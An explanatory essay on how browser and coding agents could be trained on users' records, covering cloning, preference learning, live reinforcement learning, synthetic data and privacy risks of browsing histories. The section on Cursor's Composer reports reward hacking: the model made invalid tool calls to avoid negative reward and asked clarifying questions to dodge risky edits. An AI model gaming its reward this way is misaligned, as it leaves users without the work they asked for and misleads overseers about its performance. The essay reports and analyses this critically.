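OpenAI trained GPT-3, an early language model, to imitate human browsing four years before the company released a browser. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes the text-only browser that OpenAI built for the model to research answers to questions. At each step, the model received the question, part of the current page and a few other details, and replied with a command, such as to run a search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. GPT-3 could read the pages but could not use the commands without further training,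 so the researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations from people using a graphical version of the browser. They then trained GPT-3 to predict the person's command at each step. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

This data needed much less preparation than the record of the shoe errand. The question was the goal, the demonstrators saw essentially the same information as the model, and each action they took in the browser was already a valid command. They also had instructions to write relevant answers and support them with trustworthy references. Ordinary users have no such instructions and are often distracted or in a hurry.

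A cloned model imitates the mistakes in its examples as well as the good steps. Its own mistakes may also lead to more. If it clicks an advert and lands on a page that no demonstrator visited, it has no example of how to get back.

#### Copying only what worked

One remedy is to leave out trajectories labelled as failures and clone the rest using the same formula. The examples can then come from the agent as well as from people. The agent attempts many tasks, and the next model learns from the attempts that succeeded.

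A single label for a whole errand can be wrong for some of its steps. The shoe errand ended in a purchase, so it would count as a success, and the model would learn to add the $84 pair that the shopper rejected to the cart. To prevent this, the developer could leave out any step that the person later reversed. When an errand fails at the last step, discarding it also discards all the good steps before it.

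### Preference pairs from takeovers

A takeover can indicate that the person's step was better than the agent's. The developer stores the two actions as a preference pair and trains a *reward model*, which gives each action a numerical score. The probability that the person's action is the better one depends on the difference between the scores:

P(person's action is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(person's score − agent's score))

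The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. If both actions have the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the person's action scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Training therefore raises the score of the person's action relative to the other. Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the agent directly to make it more likely to take the preferred action.

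Nakano and colleagues used this formula for answers. They collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which people judged which of two answers to the same question was better, and trained the reward model on about 16,000 of them. They counted a tie as a probability of one half.

Takeovers cost the developer nothing extra, but they yield less reliable comparisons than WebGPT's, in which both answers responded to the same question. The agent chose the $84 shoes from a list, whereas the shopper took over later, from the cart. For a fair comparison, the developer would have to go back to the list and compare the $94 shoes with the $84 ones there, assuming both were on it.

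The developer would also need to know why the person stepped in. Gemini in Chrome may prompt the user to take over before a payment, even when the agent has done everything right. Users might also take over because they get impatient or change their minds. If the developer counted every takeover as a correction, the model would learn to treat handing over a payment as a mistake rather than a safeguard.

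### Success labels from users' behaviour

Few users rate an errand when it is over. A developer can instead use *implicit feedback*, which is a sign of satisfaction or failure read from behaviour, such as a completed purchase or a takeover. It can train a reward model to predict that sign from the trajectory. If y is 1 for an apparent success and 0 for an apparent failure, and p is the predicted probability of success, the loss for one errand is

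loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The trained reward model can score errands that no user reacted to, including practice runs on copies of websites. But if the labels are wrong, the model will repeat their errors across all those errands.

Neither a purchase nor an abandoned cart reliably shows whether the agent succeeded. A shopper might pay for a $94 pair of shoes, find that they pinch and return them ten days later, long after the trajectory ended with a confirmation page and a success label. Another might abandon a cart because the agent found the right shoe and the shopper went to a local shop to try it on. Likewise, someone who asks whether a shoe comes in wide sizes and closes the tab five seconds later may have got the answer or given up.

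A company could improve the labels by following the user for longer. It might check whether the shopper visits a returns page, gets an email about a refund, or searches for running shoes again the next week. This would make the feedback more accurate but reduce the user's privacy, because the company would have to keep more of the browsing history and link it to the original task. Even then, a company with an interest in sales would have its own reason to count a purchase as a success.

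### Reinforcement learning on live use

In *reinforcement learning*, the developer trains a model by having it try actions and strengthening those that earn a higher numerical reward. The model no longer has to match a recorded click, so it can find better ways of doing a task than its examples contain. It can also find ways to earn the reward without doing the task, which is known as reward gaming or reward hacking. Developers often subtract a penalty when the model moves too far from its starting point:

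objective = average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

A larger β keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour.

Nakano and colleagues trained the cloned WebGPT model further with reinforcement learning, using their reward model to score each final answer. People preferred the resulting answers to the cloned model's 58% of the time. A simpler method, in which the cloned model wrote 64 answers and the researchers used the one the reward model scored highest, raised this to 68%. People also preferred answers chosen this way to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. The comparisons used to train the reward model thus helped the model do slightly better than the people it had copied, which the researchers would not have expected from the demonstrations alone.

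People gave their judgements in WebGPT for research, whereas Cursor takes rewards from customers as they work with Composer, its model for writing and editing code. This is the most fully documented case of training on rewards from customers at work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains that Cursor first used the method on Tab, its feature for suggesting edits, and then on Composer.

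Each cycle begins when Cursor releases a version of Composer to users. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor converts billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these interactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model, tests whether it has become worse, and releases it if the results are good. The whole process takes about five hours, so the rewards come from the same version of the model that Cursor is training, or nearly the same one. With older data, training could push a behaviour past the point where it still helps. Even fresh data is noisy, and Cursor needs a lot of it to make progress.

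Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but they could still matter because Cursor can update the product several times a day. Cursor does not report sample sizes, error margins, or how many update cycles produced the gains.

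#### How Composer gamed its reward

Composer learned to exploit the reward at least twice. In one case, the exploit involved tool calls, which Composer has to make in a valid format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

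The other case was harder to detect. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and code it did not write could not lower its score, so Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it stop asking. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply.

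Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training creates more opportunities for gaming than a simulation, because the model can exploit any part of the system that collects and scores the data. But they consider gaming harder to get away with, since real users want their work done and will react if it isn't. This is plausible for failures that users notice, but a user may not realise that a model asking a sensible-sounding question is avoiding a difficult edit.

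A browser agent could learn unwanted habits from the way a developer filters and scores its records. If the developer discarded all errands that users took over, the agent might learn to hand difficult ones back. If the developer penalised every takeover, the agent might learn not to hand over control before a payment. Rewarding completed purchases could teach it to avoid questions that might make the shopper reconsider.

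Coding also gives clearer feedback than shopping. Cursor usually gets a user's reaction within an hour and can check whether an edit is still in the code. It expects feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, since users will judge a complete result. That might be true of browser errands too, although shoppers can have weeks to return a purchase. Coding is also unusually easy to simulate. Jackson and colleagues find the user much harder to simulate than the computer, and a browser developer also has to imitate thousands of changing websites.

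Companies can use implicit feedback without training on it. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month to suggest edits in its coding assistant, Copilot. It tries the most promising ones on a small share of real requests and tracks how often users accept or hide the suggestions. At this stage, users' reactions help GitHub decide which model to release but do not become training examples. A company that promises to "improve" its product with usage data could mean either training on the data or using it in other ways. OpenAI separated the two in Atlas, and said it did not train the model on the diagnostic logs shared under "Help improve browsing & search".

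### What browser makers have disclosed

OpenAI and Google both state that they train on user data. In the published summaries of training data that the European Union's AI Act requires, neither company confirms or rules out that this includes browsing records or agent trajectories. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must disclose whether it trained a model on data from users' interactions with any of its products, and describe those products.

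OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, dated 2 September 2026, states that the training data includes data from OpenAI's other products. It explains that OpenAI may use interactions from people "using products such as ChatGPT, and Codex", subject to their settings. It does not mention Atlas, but "such as" could cover other products, and OpenAI's cloud browser and Chrome extension are parts of ChatGPT and Codex. Some of the training data dates from as late as 6 August 2026, three days before Atlas closed, so the timing would have allowed OpenAI to include Atlas records.

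OpenAI wrote when it retired Atlas that it was building on what it had learned from the browser, and listed improvements such as multiple tabs, downloads and better navigation. Engineers could learn all of this from bug reports and complaints, so the statement is weak evidence that OpenAI trained on browsing records. A better browsing agent would not be proof either, because OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra on synthetic data and on tasks that it and its suppliers created, some with experienced professionals.

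Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family. Its only example of user data is chats with Gemini Apps, but the words "such as" introduce that example, so the data may include other kinds. The summary does not mention Chrome. The knowledge cut-off for Gemini 3 Pro is January 2025, eight months before Gemini reached Chrome's desktop users in the United States. This does not rule out training on browsing data from Gemini in Chrome, because Google reserves the right to update its models after the cut-off and the summary also covers later members of the family. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists data from users of Google's products in general terms.

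Google's privacy terms cover more data than its summary does. In August 2026, Google said that Gemini Apps collects information about the steps its technology takes to do tasks (Google, 2026). Those steps could include much of an agent trajectory, though Google has not said that it trains on them.

Anthropic is permitted to train on data from its Chrome extension. However, according to its *Is my data used for model training*, as of November 2025, the company generally excludes the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive. A document that Claude retrieves through the Drive connector would therefore normally stay out of training, while the same document open in a Chrome tab might not. This policy, too, covers what Anthropic may use and does not specify what went into any particular model.

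Microsoft does not name Edge among the consumer services whose data helps train Copilot's models. Perplexity's position is even less clear. In December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker by researchers in Ireland, listed 80 published summaries and 46 models with missing summaries. Perplexity appears in neither list. This does not establish that it broke the rules, since the researchers list only models they believe require a summary.

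The summaries would leave out a lot even if they named every product. Kieran Maynard, who collects them, points out in a July 2026 blog post, *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, that developers have to disclose whether they used a type of data but not how much, and that nobody audits their answers. A developer that trained on a thousand conversations and one that trained on a billion would both answer yes. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) gave most summaries a C for transparency and lower grades for usefulness. California's disclosure law has produced little more detail. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic described their training data in broad terms, without details of specific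 datasets.

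## How much real users' records add to other training data

Instead of using users' browsing records, developers can mainly pay people to do tasks, have agents do invented tasks, or work out the clicks in public tutorial videos. How useful users' records are for training depends on what they add to the data from these sources.

### Paying people to demonstrate

For *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), annotators recorded 22,625 tasks on their own computers. A background program captured the screen, mouse and keyboard as they worked in more than 140 applications and on 190 websites. The average task took 18.6 steps, compared with 7.3 in Mind2Web. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts the time at six months and the cost at more than $32,000, or about $1.45 a task. At that price, a million tasks would cost about $1.5 million, a lot for a university but little for a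 company that trains frontier models. Tasks that need an accountant or a lawyer would cost more.

A model learned very little from the recordings alone. When Wang and colleagues trained one only on screenshots and the actions that followed, it completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark that tests agents on a full desktop computer. More recordings brought only limited gains. The researchers then had another model write an explanation for each step, covering what was on the screen, whether the last step had worked and what to do next. A larger model, trained with these explanations and other changes to the training, scored 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. The two scores don't isolate the effect of the explanations, but separate tests confirmed that the explanations were important. A browser company can collect far more clicks than a team of annotators,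 but it would probably also need a model to explain them.

Annotators also behave differently from ordinary users. Wang and colleagues gave them a list of applications, encouraged complex tasks and rejected any with fewer than five steps. The recordings therefore show how people click but not what they would normally ask an agent to do. But the annotators signed consent forms, which keeps the legal risk low. *CUA-Suite* (2026) continues this approach with about 55 hours of continuous video of experts carrying out roughly 10,000 tasks in 87 professional desktop applications.

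### Having agents do invented tasks

Microsoft generates its training tasks automatically. For *Fara-7B* (2025), it produced multi-step web trajectories for less than $1 each. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version of the method. A model uses a summary of a website to invent a task that a certain kind of person, such as a student, might want done there. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempts the task, while another model plays the user and answers its questions. Automatic checks then reject any attempt that failed, wasted steps, or took an irreversible action without permission.

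By May 2026 this process had yielded about 1.57 million steps. Awadallah and colleagues used them, with some other data, to train three small models, which they tested on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 popular live websites. The version with 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) completed 63.4% of the tasks, compared with 34.1% for the older Fara-7B. The version with 27 billion completed 72.3%, compared with 58.3% for OpenAI's Operator, an older agent from 2025. The list of training data includes no browsing records from ordinary users.

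This is the best evidence that a developer can do without such records, but some of what the small models learned may have come from users indirectly. The small models copied GPT-5.4, which scored 83.4% on the same test, and OpenAI trains its models partly on user data. Awadallah and colleagues also treat GPT-5.4's score as a rough upper limit for models that learn by copying it. A company that already has the strongest model can't copy a better one, so it would need another method, such as reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gathers more than 30,000 such tasks from 12 benchmarks.

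Synthetic trajectories can also be wrong. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) attributes failed attempts to weak models, impossible tasks and websites that detect bots. Developers rely on automatic judges to remove the failures, but the judges make mistakes. *Back to Basics* (2026) tested one judge on 310 tasks that had a more reliable check, and only 77.5% of the attempts it accepted had succeeded. A purchase is also an imperfect label, but it records a real person's decision.

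#### Copies of signed-in websites

Tasks that need an account are harder to generate. Awadallah and colleagues did not let their browser agent log in, check out or post anything on live websites, partly because of the legal risk. Instead they built working copies of six kinds of service, including email, a calendar and a marketplace. They recorded people using the real service, then had a coding agent write a copy and fill it with an invented person's data, such as the inbox of someone at a small IT firm. People reviewed each copy, usually over three to five rounds. Because the developer controls the copy's database, it can check exactly what the browser agent changed and then reset everything.

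Fara-7B, which had trained only on the open web, completed 18.8% of the tasks on these copies, while the new 9-billion-parameter model completed 71.8%. The new model had trained on different tasks on the same copies, so the result doesn't show that it would do as well in a real inbox.

A second experiment tested whether such training carries over to real websites. The researchers copied four public sites (Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub) and trained a model on the copies. Its success rate on the live sites was 83.4%, compared with 73.4% for a model trained only on a small amount of data from other sites. The first model also had more training data, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the skills transferred to some extent, even though the live sites had adverts, delays and different layouts.

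### Inferring actions from videos

YouTube has many videos of people using software, but they don't include a record of the clicks. Song and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained a model to infer the action taken between two successive screenshots. The training data was about 600,000 actions logged by a program that clicked around live web pages. The researchers then ran the model on 53,125 video tutorials for 69 applications.

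The model got the action and its details right 91.7% of the time in a test, compared with 70.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But if errors were independent from one step to the next, only about 18% of 20-step recordings would be free of them.

Even so, training on the videos raised one small general-purpose model's score on OSWorld-Verified from 1.9% to 13.0%, and that of a model already specialised in computer use from 27.3% to 31.1%. When Song and colleagues labelled the same videos with a less accurate system, the specialised model scored 23.8%, lower than before the training. This points to an advantage of browser records: a browser can log the actual click, so the developer doesn't have to guess it. A model like Song's could still help fill the gaps that takeovers leave in the log.

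Tutorials also differ from everyday browsing. The people who make them know what they are doing and can edit out mistakes. Song and colleagues' collection covers subjects such as programming, design and audio production, but has no category for shopping. Few people publish videos of tasks such as renewing a prescription. The main legal risks of using tutorials come from copyright and the video platform's terms.

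### What production records add

Production records come from people who use a finished product for their own purposes. They contain real requests, real accounts and the user's reaction to what the agent did. Cursor's results with its coding agent are evidence that such reactions can improve a model, but there is less evidence for browser agents.

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) studied takeovers in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, using 400 web tasks that people and agents had done together, with more than 4,200 actions. Some users left the agent alone, some watched it closely, some shared the work and others took over completely. Training models to predict when a user would step in improved the accuracy of the predictions by 61.4% to 63.4%. Users rated a working agent 36.8% more useful when these models were built into it. Models could hardly learn this from synthetic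 tasks, because it depends on when real people lose patience or confidence. But 400 tasks is few enough for a company to collect from paid participants.

Even a bigger archive would usually contain only one attempt at each task and one reaction to it, because a user normally lets the agent try a task once. If a shopper rejects an $84 pair of running shoes, the developer can't tell from the record whether the agent would have done better by first asking about the width. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, found that this limitation holds back reinforcement learning. They saved a copy of each task's starting point, let the agent try other approaches from there, and had it score them using the user's reaction as a reference. This method, which uses real records to produce synthetic ones, improved two small models on both new and familiar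 tasks.

Training on the corrections users type is another way to get more from each record. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) proposes training on both what shoppers do and what they tell the agent during the conversation.

#### Buying the records

A developer without its own browser can buy records of real use. rtrvr, which makes a browser agent, offers AI developers trajectories from what it says are more than 7 million runs by over 35,000 users. Its sales page, *rtrvr data*, also offers simulated environments and tests modelled on those runs. rtrvr argues that synthetic tasks are useful for scale, but that only real tasks show the instructions people give, the unreliable pages agents encounter and the times a person has to step in. It does not publish a price or evidence that training on the runs improved a model.

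Buyers can download three sample runs. In one, a user asks for a small pack of Splenda from Amazon. The agent fails at two steps, recovers, asks for approval and places the order. The file includes the user's answer and five page states, one of which has 8,699 elements that the agent could click or type into. rtrvr replaced the delivery name, ZIP code and order number with placeholders. In another sample, the agent sends a LinkedIn message. The agent's summary lists the task as incomplete but the final check marks it as done, so the outcome label is ambiguous even in a sample chosen for display.

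The offer does not mention whether users agreed to the sale. The runs come from a narrow group, averaging about 200 per user. In one recent week, 28.8% of distinct tasks involved collecting structured information, 19% were job and other professional applications, and 11.2% involved finding and contacting people for business.

### Predicting what shoppers do

An agent can finish a task without behaving like a person, but choosing well for someone requires some knowledge of people's preferences. Several teams have tested how much models learn about these preferences from real shopping sessions.

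*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 31,865 sessions from 3,526 Amazon customers in a beta test who had agreed to data collection. The models were given the pages and actions so far and had to predict the next action, such as a search, a click on a particular item or the end of the session. The best model not trained on the sessions, DeepSeek-R1, was right 11.86% of the time. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 4.25% to 16.67% after training on the sessions, and to 17.26% when the training data included AI-written reasons for each action.

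These gains look less impressive when compared with always guessing that the user will leave without buying. Leaving made up about 14% of the actions to predict in the full collection. If the test sessions had the same mix, always guessing "leave" would have beaten DeepSeek-R1 and come close to the trained model.

*Shop-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached a higher score with 52,137 sessions and reinforcement learning. Its main model predicted 0.32% of actions exactly before training, 16.76% after learning to imitate the shoppers and 27.72% after reinforcement learning. But it correctly predicted 81.84% of session endings and only 7.39% of clicks. The scores for each kind of action imply that endings made up about 27% of the test, so always guessing "leave" would have scored about as well. The smallest model in the study almost always guessed "leave" and matched the main model's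 overall score.

The score for clicks is more informative. It rose from 0.58% to 7.39%, a real improvement given that a page can have thousands of things to click on. The model learned something about shoppers from their records, but after 52,000 sessions it still predicted more than nine out of ten clicks wrongly. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because shoppers' tastes differ.

The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may do better. However, *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports that newer models still have a similar weakness. In one of its examples, most of the models wrongly predicted that a shopper would add a product to the cart. The researchers take this as a sign that models overestimate people's interest in buying.

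More recent work tries to simulate whole sessions. In *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on screenshots and actions from a large East Asian marketplace and published 5,274 of the sessions. The simulated shopper rarely picked the same products as the real one (a hit rate of 10.45%). Annotators comparing simulated sessions with real ones found the real one more convincing 74% of the time, compared with 98% for an earlier system.

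Tang and colleagues point out that a simulator needs the behaviour that developers of ordinary agents try to remove, such as repeatedly comparing the same two products. Only real sessions contain this behaviour in its natural proportions. Hou, Chen and colleagues (2026) used real sessions more sparingly in *ShopMind*. Their system proposes several next actions, and a model trained on real shoppers' choices helps select the most lifelike one. They report behaviour 19.6% more realistic than that of the best alternative.

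A good simulator could reduce the need for live records by letting developers train agents on simulated shoppers, but building one requires real sessions. *SimPersona* (2026), for example, derives types of buyer from shops' click records, so its method doesn't work for a new shop that has none. Data is scarce outside the large companies. *OPeRA* (2025) collected 692 sessions from 51 people, some of whom also explained their actions. *Customer-R1* (October 2025) called a filtered version with 527 sessions the only public dataset of its kind.

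### Whose records they would be

A large set of records can still give a distorted picture if the people in it are unusual. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025) is a field study of how people used Perplexity's Comet browser, covering millions of desktop users and hundreds of millions of requests between 9 July and 22 October 2025. Perplexity staff co-wrote the study, and outsiders can't check its data. It does not establish that Perplexity trained on the requests.

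Use of the agent was higher in richer countries and in those where people had more years of schooling. People working in digital technology made up 28% of the agent's users and made 30% of the requests. Together with people in academia, finance, marketing and entrepreneurship, they accounted for more than 70% of both users and requests. Users who got Comet on its first day made nine times as many agent requests on average as those who joined when it became free in October, perhaps partly because they had it for longer. Most of the early users either paid for the $200-a-month plan or came from a waiting list.

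Productivity tasks, such as editing documents and managing email, made up 36% of agent requests. Learning and research followed with 21%, media with 16% and shopping with 10%. Help with course exercises was the most common single task, at 9%. The study left out business customers, but 30% of requests were still for work.

For some tasks, the requests were also concentrated on a few websites. The top five sites accounted for 97% of requests about videos and 96% of those about professional networking, but only 28% of those about managing accounts. A developer that trained on a random sample would therefore see the same few video sites often and most account pages rarely. With hundreds of millions of requests, it could select a more balanced sample, but it couldn't add people who don't use the browser or who have opted out of training. These people may include some who need help with a benefits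 form.

These figures are more than a year old, and free access has probably broadened the audience since. Customers of rtrvr send far more job applications, which suggests that each company's records mainly reflect the people its product attracts.

| Source | Cost | Scale | Realism | Main legal risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid demonstrations | About $1.45 a task for Wang and colleagues | 22,625 tasks | Real clicks, but on tasks done for pay | Low if annotators consent |
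| Synthetic tasks | Under $1 a task for *Fara-7B* | 1.57 million steps for Awadallah and colleagues | Invented requests; copies of signed-in sites | Websites' rules on bots; unintended actions |
| Public videos | No manual labelling | 53,125 videos for Song and colleagues | Real software, but skilled and edited demonstrations | Copyright; platforms' terms |
| Production records | Little to collect, more to clean; no public price from rtrvr | 7 million runs by rtrvr's count | Real requests, accounts and reactions | Privacy and consent; websites' rules |

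### Necessary, useful or replaceable

For general skill at using websites, users' records seem replaceable. Microsoft's small models completed most test tasks on popular live sites after training on invented tasks, and *BrowserForge* (2026) argues that the open web is the largest and cheapest supply of different websites to practise on. Users' records would still help developers find out what people ask for and where agents fail, so that they could generate more tasks of those kinds. This requires a good sample, but not necessarily every user's history. None of these studies trained the same agent on users' records and on an equal amount of other data, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

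Real users' records are harder to replace for tasks that require signing in. A developer can copy a typical email service or marketplace, but not every clinic, school and local council website. The Comet study suggests that account management is spread over many such sites. Users' browsers reach them every day, so production records of these tasks would be the most difficult to replace. Many of these pages are also among the most private that people open. Paid volunteers could record some of them with consent, though the cost would rise with every additional site.

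A developer doesn't need to train a model on each user's personal preferences, because the agent can get them when it does the task. To buy the right shoes, for example, the agent has to know that this shopper has wide feet. It can learn that only from the shopper or the shopper's own records, so it can read the order history or ask. Tang and colleagues likewise gave their simulator each user's profile and recent purchases as input. Training on thousands of other people's returns might teach an agent to ask about width, but it would still need this shopper's answer.

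## Removing personal information, and what stays identifiable

The pages that are hardest to replace as training data, such as those of clinics, schools and councils, also contain some of the most personal information. A developer can try to remove that information before training. Deleting a card number from a labelled form field is easier than noticing that a town, a rare illness and a child's school together point to one family. Even if the developer deletes all the page text, the list of websites a person visited may be enough to single them out.

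### How often a browsing history identifies someone

In *Replication*, three Mozilla researchers (Bird, Segall and Lopatka, 2020) repeated a 2012 study in which 94% of about 382,000 people had a browsing history that nobody else shared. They used data from 51,977 Firefox users who had agreed to share their browsing for research. A browser extension recorded the sites these users visited during one week in summer 2019, paused for a week, and then recorded another week. The researchers reduced each history to a profile of the domains the user had visited (a domain is a website's main address, without the individual page), ignoring when and how often the user visited them.

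The users had 51,035 different profiles, 99.65% of which each belonged to only one user. When the researchers kept only the 100 most visited domains, 95.31% of the remaining profiles were still unique. Users who shared a profile had mostly visited very few sites. For example, 559 users had visited Google and nothing else on a list of popular sites.

A unique profile does not identify anyone until somebody matches it to another record of the same person. To test how often this would work, Bird and colleagues compared each user's first week with everyone's second week and picked the closest profile. They measured closeness by the Jaccard distance:

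distance = 1 − (domains visited in both weeks ÷ domains visited in either week)

Suppose a shopper visits 60 domains in the first week and 50 in the second, and 40 of them appear in both weeks. The shopper visited 70 different domains in total, so the distance between the two weeks is 1 − 40/70, or 0.43. A stranger who also visited 50 domains in the second week, but shares only 15 with the shopper's first week, is at a distance of 0.84. The method would correctly match the shopper's first week to the shopper's own second week, because that distance is smaller.

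Using the 10,000 most visited domains, this simple method picked the right person out of the 19,263 users who had visited more than 50 domains about half the time. For users who had visited more than 150 domains, the rate was about 80%, though the pool was smaller, at 1,766 people.

The matching rate fell sharply when the profiles contained less detail. It was below 10% when they included only the top 100 domains. When the researchers replaced the domains with 281 subject categories, more than 97% of the profiles were still unique, but the method matched only 8.1% of the users with more than 50 domains. Uniqueness therefore overstates how easily someone could follow a person from one week to the next, and making records coarser gives some protection.

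These rates may be too high or too low for an AI-run browser. Matching gets harder as the pool of users grows, and Bird and colleagues did not test it on millions of people. Most of their users had visited 50 domains or fewer, which makes matching less reliable, and all were volunteers using Firefox in English. But the researchers deliberately used a basic method, and they cite earlier work in which a better one matched 88.2% of 2,100 users from a day's browsing. A browser company could also use visit times, full addresses and page titles.

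Matching two browsing histories identifies a person only if one of them already has a name attached. The browser's operator may hold such a history in the user's account. Large advertising companies could build one too. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had code or content on 9,823 of the 10,000 most visited domains, enough to match users almost as well as someone who saw every domain. The researchers do not claim that Alphabet did so.

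An agent trajectory contains much more than a list of domains, and some of it is personal even without identifying text. *SPILLage* (2026) separates what an agent discloses in the text it types from what it discloses through clicks and navigation, and explicit disclosures from those an observer has to infer. For example, a shopper who rejects one pair of shoes and buys a wide-fitting pair has disclosed something about their feet without typing anything. A filter that searches only for names and numbers would miss this kind of leak. *AgentTell* (2026) measures such leaks with fictional users, whose agents hold a secret while they use test websites.

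### What outsiders have seen leave the browser

Several research teams have recorded what browser assistants transmit, because companies can only misuse or lose the data they receive. In *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), Vekaria, Canino and colleagues audited ten popular AI extensions for Chrome. They visited 20 websites, half of them private, such as email, a university health portal and a messaging service. On each site, they asked the extension to summarize the page and then to answer a question about it. Software between the laptop and the internet decrypted and logged the traffic.

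Several extensions sent whole pages, including medical records and full email threads, to their makers' servers. One of them, Merlin, also sent what the researchers had typed into forms, including a social security number on the US tax authority's refund page. The makers of another, Harpa, stated in Chrome's extension store that it did not collect user data, but it collected health records, student records and personal messages.

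Perplexity's extension, by contrast, sent only the page's address, and Perplexity's server then fetched the page. The server was not signed in as the user, so it could not see private pages. The audit also found no sign that any of the ten extensions monitored scrolling and clicks when people weren't using the assistant, although some responded automatically to web searches. The published version of the study, by Vekaria and colleagues, covers nine assistants and reaches the same main conclusions. These products were add-ons, and the first version of the study appeared before any of the new AI browsers, so the results show what such software can collect rather than what Comet or Atlas did.

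Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, examined eight agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Claude for Chrome. They found from documentation and source code that seven worked only with models on a company's servers, so users could not keep page content from the provider. They also tested whether the agents gave personal information to websites, using pages they had built, including a shoe shop that hid its prices until the visitor entered an email address. They found problems with four of the eight, including ChatGPT Agent. Comet passed, but it did worse in a separate test from September 2025 by Brave, which makes a competing browser. According to Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web*, Comet copied users' conversation histories into the search boxes of other companies' websites.

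Comet may also send data when nobody is using the assistant. *Perplexity Comet leaks your entire browsing history to their servers* describes a test in which a personal website was opened with the assistant and every privacy option turned off. Comet sent the site's address to Perplexity's service for search suggestions, and a newer version did the same on 27 June 2026. Zenity Labs had confirmed only that Comet's extensions could access the browsing history, not that Comet sent any of it. But this is one person's test of one site, and the tester appears to have ties to Brave. It does not show whether Perplexity stores the addresses or trains on them. If Comet does this for every page, Perplexity receives enough to build profiles like those in the Mozilla study.

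#### Leaks to advertising and analytics companies

Companies other than the developer may also get the data. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, a 2026 study by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues from the Spanish research institute IMDEA Networks, examined nine AI assistants in general, rather than AI-run browsers. It found advertising or tracking services from other companies in all nine. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps disclosed items such as chat addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots to these companies. They often also sent a lasting identifier for the user.

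Many of these leaks are probably accidental. An assistant typically summarises each chat in a title, which it also uses as the title of the web page. Analytics code collects page titles by default, so it collects the summary too. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found the same mechanism and also found that many platforms leaked the email addresses users had registered with.

In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots. Fifteen sent the chat's address or identifier to another company. Three sent the prompt and parts of the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay a visitor's session. Gemini contacted no outside companies, but it sent the page title to Google's own analytics service. Private chat modes reduced the tracking substantially.

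A chat's web address reveals more if anyone who has it can open the chat. In LeakyLM, an earlier disclosure, the IMDEA researchers reported that Grok and Perplexity sent such addresses to trackers. In a critical post also titled *LeakyLM*, the blogger ndurner quotes the researchers' admission that they did not yet have evidence of trackers reading the conversations, and argues that the evidence against ChatGPT and Claude was much weaker. Perplexity seems to have removed one of the trackers in April 2026.

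None of these studies tested the titles of browser tasks. But if an assistant titles an agent's tasks in the same way, a title such as "Wide shoes for bunions" could reach an analytics company. The developer could later remove personal information from its own copy before training, but not from the copy it had already sent.

### Safeguards between the page and the training set

As of early 2026, OpenAI described several common safeguards for Atlas's browser memories, but it described them only for memories, not for training data.

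**Excluding sites.** The surest safeguard is not to collect a page. OpenAI blocked summaries on some sites, but did not publish the list or say whether it included clinics and banks. Any list will miss some small sites, as well as sensitive pages on ordinary sites, such as a supermarket's page for pregnancy tests. A developer that excluded all email, health and government sites from its training data would also lose the records that are hardest to get elsewhere.

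Atlas's option to summarise pages on the device kept their contents from OpenAI, but the summaries could still be sensitive. One of OpenAI's sample memories records that the user is planning a trip to Big Sur and names the sites they consulted. OpenAI did not say whether it received the summaries made on the device. Such summaries could help a developer learn what people want to do, but an agent trained on them could not learn which button to click.

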